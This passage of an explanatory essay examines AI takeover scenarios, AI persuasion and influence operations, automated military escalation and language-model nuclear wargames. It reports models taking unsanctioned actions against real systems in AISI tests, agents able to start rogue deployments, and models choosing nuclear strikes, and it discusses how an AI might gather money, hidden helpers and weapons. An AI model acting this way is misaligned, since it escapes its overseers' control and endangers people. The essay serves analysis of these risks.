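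The conversations shifted opinions by about 9 points on average. They were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, whereas tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. Combining every feature that increased persuasion shifted opinions by about 16 points, but nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

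Effects on candidate choice can be smaller. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had models argue for a candidate before the 2024 American presidential election. A model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. Most people stayed on the same side of the scale, so a shift of 4 points doesn't mean that 4% changed their vote. Participants in both studies had agreed to take part and talked with the model for several minutes, which a propagandist can't count on.

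OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two influence campaigns whose main difficulty was getting an audience. Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, across both campaigns, false stories in established news outlets seem to have reached more people than fake social media accounts did. The operators reported that one of these stories prompted a response from a member of the European Parliament, but they had an obvious reason to impress their bosses.

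The Russian operation reached further. It aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of its claims drew official denials. OpenAI placed it in Category 5 on a six-level impact scale, the highest rating for any operation the company had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But AI may have contributed little to that reach, because the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports, though they also used it to make fake leaked documents.

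Much of the material came from people the Russians had recruited in Latin America for a front organisation called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees apparently did their research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russia. Their employer seems to have been a made-up person called Mia Clark, and an AI with its own aims could also hide behind a false identity like this.

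## Could an AI with no robots overpower people who have armies?

An AI that hid behind an invented employer might hire a few researchers, but overpowering people who have armies would take far more. The argument that it could do so has four premises:

1. The AI has aims that conflict with people's, and it acts on them.
2. It outmatches people in planning and technical work.
3. It can reach money, computers and people.
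4. It can turn these into physical force before anyone stops it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known early case that an AI without robots could overpower humanity in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers" such as hacking, manipulating people, making money and inventing weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that even AIs only about as capable as skilled people could win if there were enough of them. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), put more weight on the gap in ability. They compare it to playing the best chess program, where a person can safely predict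 that they will lose even though they can't predict the program's moves.

The strongest chess programs have ratings of about 3,500 and the strongest humans about 2,800, according to *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, a 2023 essay by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI. Under the standard formula, a player rated 700 points lower can expect 1/(1 + 10^(700/400)) points a game, or about 1.7 points in 100 games. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces. A program with only a king can't checkmate anybody, however well it plays, and an AI with no robots starts in roughly that position. It would have to get its pieces from people, by recruiting helpers, earning money, using equipment it had hacked or been entrusted with, or developing new technology.

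Modest disagreements about the premises lead to large disagreements about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument a 66% chance. At 50% each, the figure is 6%. But estimating the four chances separately and multiplying them would be a mistake, because an AI that was much better than people at planning would also be better at getting money and avoiding defeat.

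### Do AI models have conflicting aims?

An AI wouldn't have to hate people to come into conflict with them. Bostrom pointed out that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and that an AI can't pursue its goal once somebody has switched it off. This applies even to a dull goal, like that of the AI in Musk's story about defence stocks. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers train a model until it behaves well rather than writing its aims into it, and that quite different aims could produce the same good behaviour. Baydin, McIlraith and colleagues (2023), a group that included Stuart Russell, warned that companies were shifting towards general-purpose systems that can act and pursue goals by themselves.

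Tests have since caught models overstepping their instructions. In an AISI exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is far too high, but overstepping in an assigned exercise is different from having a lasting aim of one's own.

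Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models got into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. These are weaker evidence about the models' aims, since the models had some reason to think the targets weren't real. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, and a model without access could hardly have caused such an incident, so a rate of four in 481 million would understate how often these incidents happen when a model has access.

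In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that judgment for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

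Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not investigate the models independently. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. If the models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough, that reassurance will not last as they improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. There is good evidence that models overstep their instructions, but the idea that one will have a lasting aim it would fight people over is still conjecture.

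### Planning and technical work

METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to focus on. METR (2026) concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to establish the upper limit of its ability.

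By November the public models could do more. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured each model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, in about nine months. But a plan that fails half the time is not much use against an army, and the trend may not last.

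Bostrom's scenario depends heavily on AI that improves AI. METR investigated this at Anthropic, with access to private data, and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's commentary on the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), says that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR agreed in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already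 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. Overpowering an army is an extremely open-ended task against an opponent that adapts, and an AI could not practice with repeated real attempts. AI already outperforms most people at many technical tasks, but there is no comparable evidence that it can do so at planning on this scale.

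### How many copies could run

Karnofsky argues that even if one AI could not do much alone, there would be a great many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. Using a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimated that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves.

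For a model closer to today's, the number is much smaller. Suppose that training took 10²⁶ operations and that the model uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token. At about two operations per parameter, a token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so the computation used for training could produce 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens. At 20 tokens a second, a copy produces about 630 million tokens a year. The same computation could therefore run about 800,000 copies for a year, fewer than the number of people in the American armed forces.

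Reaching a figure like Karnofsky's would take a much larger training run. For example, the computation used in a training run of 10³⁰ operations could run about 317 million copies for a year if each used 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is 400 times as many copies as in the example above, because the total computation is 10,000 times as large and each copy uses 25 times as much.

The owner of a model can also run it on more chips than the training budget implies. If a data-centre chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it could run 100 copies of the model in the example at once.

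| Computing used | Operations per token | Copies running for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 × 10¹¹ | 800,000 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 8 million |
| 100,000 chips, running constantly | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10 million |
| 10 million chips, running constantly | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 billion |

Karnofsky's number is therefore not absurd. To reach it, an AI would need either a far larger training budget or something like 3 million chips, which their owners would want back. Better efficiency would also help, as the second row shows, but developers often use such gains to run a bigger model that needs more compute per token. The table is also somewhat generous, because chips usually do fewer useful operations per second when generating text than when training a model.

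It isn't obvious how a copy compares with a human worker. A copy can work 168 hours a week, so 800,000 copies can work as many hours as about 3.4 million people with 40-hour jobs. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a million copies are less useful than a million different experts. The 800,000 may be enough for a large research programme, but they are far short of the population "in the same ballpark" as humanity's that Karnofsky had in mind. At this scale, his argument does depend on the AIs being better than people.

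### Money, computers and helpers

The best-supported claim is that an AI can gain access to money, computers and people. AI agents already break into networks, and conversations with models shift opinions. Models can also earn money by doing paid work, although that money currently belongs to whoever runs them. Nobody has shown an AI doing all of this for its own purposes over a long period while people try to stop it.

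Lee doubts that an AI could find the helpers it would need. It might trick gullible people into sending it money, but Lee thinks it would need co-conspirators who work for months or years and keep the secret from their friends and families. People trust old friends more than strangers, and an AI has no old friends and can't meet anyone in person.

This underrates how much people will do for an ordinary employer. The staff of the Russian front organisation in Latin America apparently did not know whom they were working for, and most of those who worked on the first atomic bomb did not know what they were building. But both groups had human organisers, and the bomb-builders had a government that could keep outsiders away from the sites. Unwitting employees are also more likely to ask questions or quit when the work starts to look like preparation for war. An AI could probably find people to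 do many separate jobs, but it is much less clear that it could keep a large armed project going.

### Manpower, factories and resources

Lee's main objection is that intelligence alone doesn't produce power over the physical world, and his example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that a fission bomb might be possible, but he couldn't build one by himself. He wrote to President Roosevelt, and the resulting project employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. When the bombs were ready, President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use them.

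New technology might get around this if it needed little equipment. Bostrom mentioned self-replicating nanotechnology, microscopic machines that build more of themselves. Lee replies that a major scientific review in 2006 could not determine whether such machines were feasible, and that he knows of no meaningful progress since. The nearest existing technology is the computer chip, and a single chip factory costs billions. Lee's scepticism about any particular invention is reasonable. Bostrom answers that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any a human can describe. That may be true, but it is impossible to test, and it would be just as hard to refute if the AI had no workable plan.

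An AI without robots would need people to repair power lines, replace servers and deliver spare parts, at least until machines could do the work. If it defeated people, it would lose that labour. Lee argues that the internet would quickly stop if the staff of the big network companies died. Even Amazon, with all its staff and money, gave up on restoring some of the data centres that Iran had struck.

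Lee therefore wants people to stay firmly in control of physical systems, whatever the AI's aims turn out to be. He proposes separating the computers that run power plants and pipelines from the internet, putting workers on site, keeping human operators in charge of military drones, and being careful about how many self-driving cars and humanoid robots to deploy. These precautions would also help against terrorists and hostile governments, so they are worth taking even if no AI ever goes wrong. They are not perfect, since Stuxnet reached a plant that had no internet connection.

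Lee was reassured by how little damage hackers had done. An expert gave him the three most significant attacks on physical infrastructure in about 15 years: Stuxnet, the 2015 power cut in Ukraine, and the 2021 ransomware attack that shut the Colonial Pipeline in the United States for a few days. Lee wrote that attacks 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging would still be a nuisance. That would mean 20 attacks a year. If each were like the Ukrainian one but ten times as large, each would cut off more than 2 million customers for several hours. This would be worse than a nuisance, but far short of conquest. However, the estimate assumes that the attacks come one at a time, and an AI trying to overpower a country would have good reason to launch them together.

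### Weapons that armies hand over

In 2023, Lee assumed that a rogue AI "would start out without control of any of these physical resources". His case is weaker now because militaries are themselves connecting AI to weapons, from Russia's V2U drones to the Pentagon's network of AI agents. Karnofsky had expected that people would, by default, create huge numbers of AIs and let them operate robots and weapons because doing so would be useful.

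The software in a V2U drone is a small program that recognises objects and has no aims beyond its mission. A frontier model in a data centre can't take over a drone that carries no radio, so the autonomy that protects such a drone from jamming also protects it from being hijacked in flight. The danger is that its software could be corrupted before then, in the factory or during an update, and one corrupted version could affect every drone that receives it.

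A model that advises a headquarters is closer to what Karnofsky feared, because it is far more capable and people act on what it produces. It still can't fire weapons itself. If it consistently left out certain threats or recommended the wrong buildings, its influence would depend on how well staff checked its work, and in Minab staff reportedly trusted the software too much. But misleading an army into a bad strike is much easier than commanding that army. Drones and missiles also run out, and people have to build, load and launch more. An AI that helped one human faction seize power could rely on the faction's soldiers to do this work.

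The reply to Lee is therefore partly right. An AI may no longer have to build a force from nothing, but it would have to keep control of an existing force after its human owners noticed something was wrong.

### RAND's extinction scenarios

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, examines three ways in which an AI might try to kill everyone: starting a nuclear war, creating and spreading pathogens, and deliberately altering the climate. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he considers pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom.

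To succeed, an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it were gone. These requirements largely match the four premises, except that RAND, like Lee, puts more emphasis on the AI's survival afterwards.

The researchers found that causing human extinction would be possible but extremely difficult. They thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to do it and considered pandemics a bigger threat, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. People are numerous, scattered and adaptable, so even enormous disasters leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000 alive. To kill the survivors, the AI would have to find them in remote places while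 the industries that supplied its chips and electricity were collapsing.

Extinction is a much higher bar than defeat, though. Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and containing people would not require hunting down every survivor. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would also fall far short of extinction, the outcome RAND examined. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the researchers thought AI could still cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. Governments control the last two conditions. Vermeer wants stronger safety measures and planning, but does not want to shut down AI research.

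RAND's study is useful mainly because it states what would have to go wrong. Its authors could judge only the routes they could think of, so the study can't estimate how likely that is with an AI much more capable than they are. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares face the same limitation but draw the opposite conclusion from it. Whether software could gain enough physical force to overpower armies therefore remains a matter of conjecture.

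### How much time there would be to react

Under the last premise, the AI also succeeds before anyone stops it. METR studied an early part of this problem in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, asking whether agents inside the companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. This is evidence about whether an AI could briefly escape notice, and is far from showing that one could hold out against a government.

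Lee expects any takeover to be gradual, over several decades, with plenty of time to change course. He also expects billions of AIs with different goals, many of which would help defenders. Karnofsky thinks such a balance of power would fail if the AIs coordinated against people, and that warning signs might not help much, since civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs but still start quickly. Their disagreement depends on whether AIs built by rival companies and governments would side with one another. Copies of one model might well cooperate, but it is speculation that rivals' models would, and the AI that a government uses for defence would presumably be a different model from the one attacking it.

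Institutions are another reason to expect a slower course. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, makes this case. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and objects to treating it as a separate species. In a newer essay with Bommasani, they argue that the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. For example, clinical trials would still take years even if AI discovered drugs much faster. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI that automates AI research. They want a broad set of defences, with much more attention to resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover.

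This argument is persuasive for an AI that spreads through society because people adopt it. It applies less well to one that breaks into computers, which doesn't need a regulator's approval. Slow institutions can also delay defences such as software fixes. Armies at war also tend to adopt AI faster than hospitals do. Maven and AI-guided drones both spread quickly, and commanders who are losing soldiers have strong reasons to skip slow checks. Institutions will therefore probably slow AI least in the organisations that own the weapons.

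## How automated decisions could start or widen a war

AI could cause a war without rebelling. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current systems could help trigger one by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding people with information during a crisis. Rival machines could react to each other before anybody can intervene. People could act on a false alarm because they have no time to check it, and leaders could take more risks when they are sending machines instead of soldiers.

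### Machines reacting to machines

The stock market has already had an accident of this kind. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them over the next twenty. According to American regulators, an investor's program had started selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a pace that depended on trading volume. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. An automatic five-second pause in trading stopped the slide on the futures exchange, and stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

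Two armed forces could fall into a similar loop. Suppose each side's software answers every attack with 20% more force than it received. After ten responses, the attacks are about six times as strong as the first. Leaders would have ten days to telephone the other side if staff took a day over each response, but only 50 seconds if software took five seconds. If each response were instead 10% weaker than the last attack, the attacks would shrink to about a third of their original strength after ten responses. Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when both sides' rules also escalate the fighting, and neither side can check this beforehand because armies keep such rules secret. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) predicts that the first direct clash between rival military AIs will happen in a real confrontation.

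Nobody can pause a war for five seconds, as an exchange can pause trading, or cancel a missile strike like a trade. But weapons move more slowly than trades. Drones need fuel, ammunition and time to fly, so the fastest automated exchanges would probably happen in cyberspace or between forces already within range of each other, such as two drone fleets patrolling the same strait. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* lists an incident with conventionally armed autonomous weapons as one possible route to nuclear war. No known war has started this way. Governments could reduce the risk by having software hold fire after a set number of responses until a person approves more, though a commander under attack might well switch that limit off.

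### False alarms and too little time

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, and that it is unclear whether an AI would have reached the same conclusion. Programmers could now easily give a computer Petrov's rule about small attacks, but the next false alarm will probably look different.

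Other crews have trusted their software. In March 2003, the software of an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

Suppose a country has ten serious false alarms a year, and human checks catch 99% of them. The checks then miss about one every ten years. If they catch only 90%, they miss about one a year.

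| Share of false alarms caught | Number missed per year | Chance of missing at least one in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 63% |
| 90% | 1 | Almost 100% |

These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. A missed false alarm does not by itself start a war, because someone still has to order a response and others may object. The model also does not include real attacks. Officers who dismissed every alarm would catch 100% of the false ones, but they would also dismiss any real warning.

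More importantly, it treats all alarms alike. Suppose nine of the ten come in calm periods, when people catch 99.9% of them, and one comes during a crisis, when they catch 90%. The average is still about 99%, but more than nine in ten of the missed alarms now happen in a crisis, when leaders are most likely to believe them. Software may also perform worse in a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

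The time to verify a nuclear attack and weigh a response is also shrinking. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Missiles that glide and manoeuvre, partly thanks to AI-enabled guidance, could cut it to less than ten minutes because defenders detect them later.

Better software could give leaders more time to decide. In November 1979, data from an exercise got into the live American warning computers, which displayed a full-scale Soviet attack. Officers had to check with radar stations and satellites, which showed no attack. A program could compare those sources almost at once. In a 15-minute window, cutting the analysis from ten minutes to one would leave leaders 14 minutes instead of five.

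That benefit depends on people continuing to check. Suppose better software cuts false alarms from ten a year to two, but automation bias lowers the share that people catch from 99% to 95%. People would still miss one every ten years on average. AI could make warning systems safer, but fewer false alarms alone would not prove that it had.

### Risking machines instead of soldiers

Leaders may be more tempted to use force when they can send a drone, because they won't have to explain a dead or captured pilot. In survey experiments for *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops.

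Losing a drone also seems to provoke less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play versions of a crisis in which the enemy shot down one or the other. Those who lost a drone responded with less force, but players were more willing to send drones on risky missions.

Real incidents fit this pattern. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the 150 deaths it might cause were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Iran said it had spared a nearby American plane with 35 people on board. In March 2023, a Russian fighter hit an American drone over the Black Sea and forced it down. The United States protested but did not retaliate.

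Drone attacks that kill people can provoke a stronger response. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States responded by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Leaders showed restraint in the other cases because there were no casualties, and they might have been more aggressive if relations had been worse or a different president had been in office.

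Whether drones make war less likely overall depends on how many more risky missions countries fly because they have them. If a country flies five times as many, and each is a quarter as likely to lead to retaliation, retaliations rise by 25%. If it flies only three times as many, they fall by 25%. Nobody has measured these figures for real countries. Even in Ukraine, where drones carry out most strikes, armies still need soldiers to hold ground, and many of them die.

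### Language models as national leaders

All these mechanisms can work with quite simple software. Researchers have also tested what language models do when they play the leaders themselves.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment. Eight fictional nations, all run by the same language model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios.

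All five models escalated at first, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and some did so suddenly. None de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions, or an average of 1.2 times per simulation. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

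These models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer ones. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and warned that their prompts probably affected the results.

Rivera and colleagues noted that people tend to be more cautious in similar games. Max Lamparth and colleagues tested this more directly in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) by giving models and national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario. But people don't always avoid escalation either. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame whose players ended up in a nuclear exchange.

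### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more demanding test. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

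In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of the fighting. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on the opponent's homeland. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
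| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concession or surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

In war games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 never beat another model and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games. When there was a deadline, it won 75% of its games and used the weapons in all of them. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have missed its most dangerous behaviour. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

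The models explained their choices much as strategists might. Claude argued that backing down would show "every rival worldwide" that pressure worked. Gemini threatened to attack cities, writing that "we either win together or perish together". GPT-5.2 described its nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Payne found mixed evidence on whether these explanations determined what the models did.

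### How far the rules produced the results

In Payne's game, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side could win by gaining enough of it. Deaths did not count toward victory. In games without a deadline, Claude escalated steadily and won all six of its matches against other models, while GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost. A model that escalates under these rules may simply be playing well.

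The game also had random accidents, which could make a nuclear-level action more severe but never less. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that two of the three all-out wars resulted from these accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a large campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Its 14% in the table therefore reflects bad luck as well as its own extreme choices.

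Another objection in the critique is to headlines about the 95% figure, because even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes or worse in at most 11% of its actions. The two figures are compatible because an average game had about 31 actions. If each action had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95% of games would include at least one. The figure per game matters more for a real crisis, since a single nuclear strike would be a catastrophe.

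In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used different rules from Payne's game and got a calmer result. Their models could write any move they liked and set their own aims. The two nuclear-armed sides avoided war, even after one received extra tactical weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and couldn't say which difference mattered most.

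Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the models' behavior comes from their training texts. Published writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats than about how to accept defeat, and to deter enemies, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie also argue that a game between models provides evidence only about models, not about how people would behave.

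The largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy instead of a contest for territory. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In half of the 151 scenarios, the models had to choose how far a nuclear-armed country should escalate a crisis. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers to these scenarios, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

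GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so newer models alone don't explain the low rate of nuclear use. One study measures the share of answers and the other the share of games, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but Payne's rules probably explain a large part of the difference. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because a real government in a crisis would also have aims and deadlines.

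The models' answers also depended on which countries were involved. The models in Jensen and colleagues' study recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in the countries' policies. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) reports a difference that is harder to defend, from a small informal test of Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model had to decide whether to save 1,000 of its own civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It attacked in none of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. A larger model from the same family, Opus 5.5, did not show this pattern.

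### What models could change without a launch button

AI Frontiers calls the scenario unrealistic because no government will hand a nuclear launch decision to a chatbot. Elected leaders would face public outrage, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. Armies also have little need for AI in these decisions, since most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none for nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control.

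A model could influence a decision without making it. The Pentagon's new network of AI agents is meant to offer commanders options within seconds. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that xAI has agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that machines probably won't make launch decisions and that AI will probably have its main effect on how people think about escalation and bargaining.

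The model that least often recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons still did so in 8% of its answers. If a staff asked it ten unrelated questions of this kind, the chance of at least one such recommendation would be 57%. With the model that did so most often, at 23%, the chance would be 93%. Leaders could reject the recommendation, but AI Frontiers notes that people under time pressure tend to fix on the first proposals they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days and had time to discard them.

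The advice may also depend on chance. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24%, some answers recommended a nuclear option and others a non-nuclear one, an inconsistency that an officer who asked only once would not see.

*Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI's summary of a benchmark it built with CSIS, recommends repeating each test question because a model's answers can vary. A headquarters could do the same and show leaders the range of answers. That would reveal an unstable model, but not one that gives the same bad advice every time. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, that no wargame using a language model should inform plans, policy or the response to a crisis without an argument for its safety that others can audit.

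The LessWrong critique proposes letting AI question or veto an escalation but never start one. Such a system might have backed up Petrov when he judged the 1983 missile warning to be false. But an enemy who learned how to trigger the veto could delay the response to a real attack, so leaders would probably insist on being able to override it.

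## Which states and groups gain power from AI-directed force

AI also affects who wins a war. Cheap drones help weaker states and armed groups destroy expensive equipment. But the chips, data and factories needed for the best AI are scarce, and the strongest states have most of them.

### What it costs to shoot down a drone

Most estimates put the price of an Iranian Shahed, a long-range attack drone, at $20,000 to $50,000. A Patriot interceptor, an American missile that can shoot it down, costs about $4 million. Ukraine also uses small interceptor drones, which typically cost a few thousand dollars.

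Suppose an attacker sends 100 Shaheds at $35,000 each, or $3.5 million in total, and the defender wants to stop them all. The table shows the average cost of doing so with each of three kinds of interceptor. The prices are approximate and the success rates are assumptions.

| Interceptor | Price each | Success rate | Number needed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 90% | 111 | $444 million |
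| Coyote, a small American jet-powered interceptor | $100,000 | 80% | 125 | $12.5 million |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | 70% | 143 | $0.43 million |

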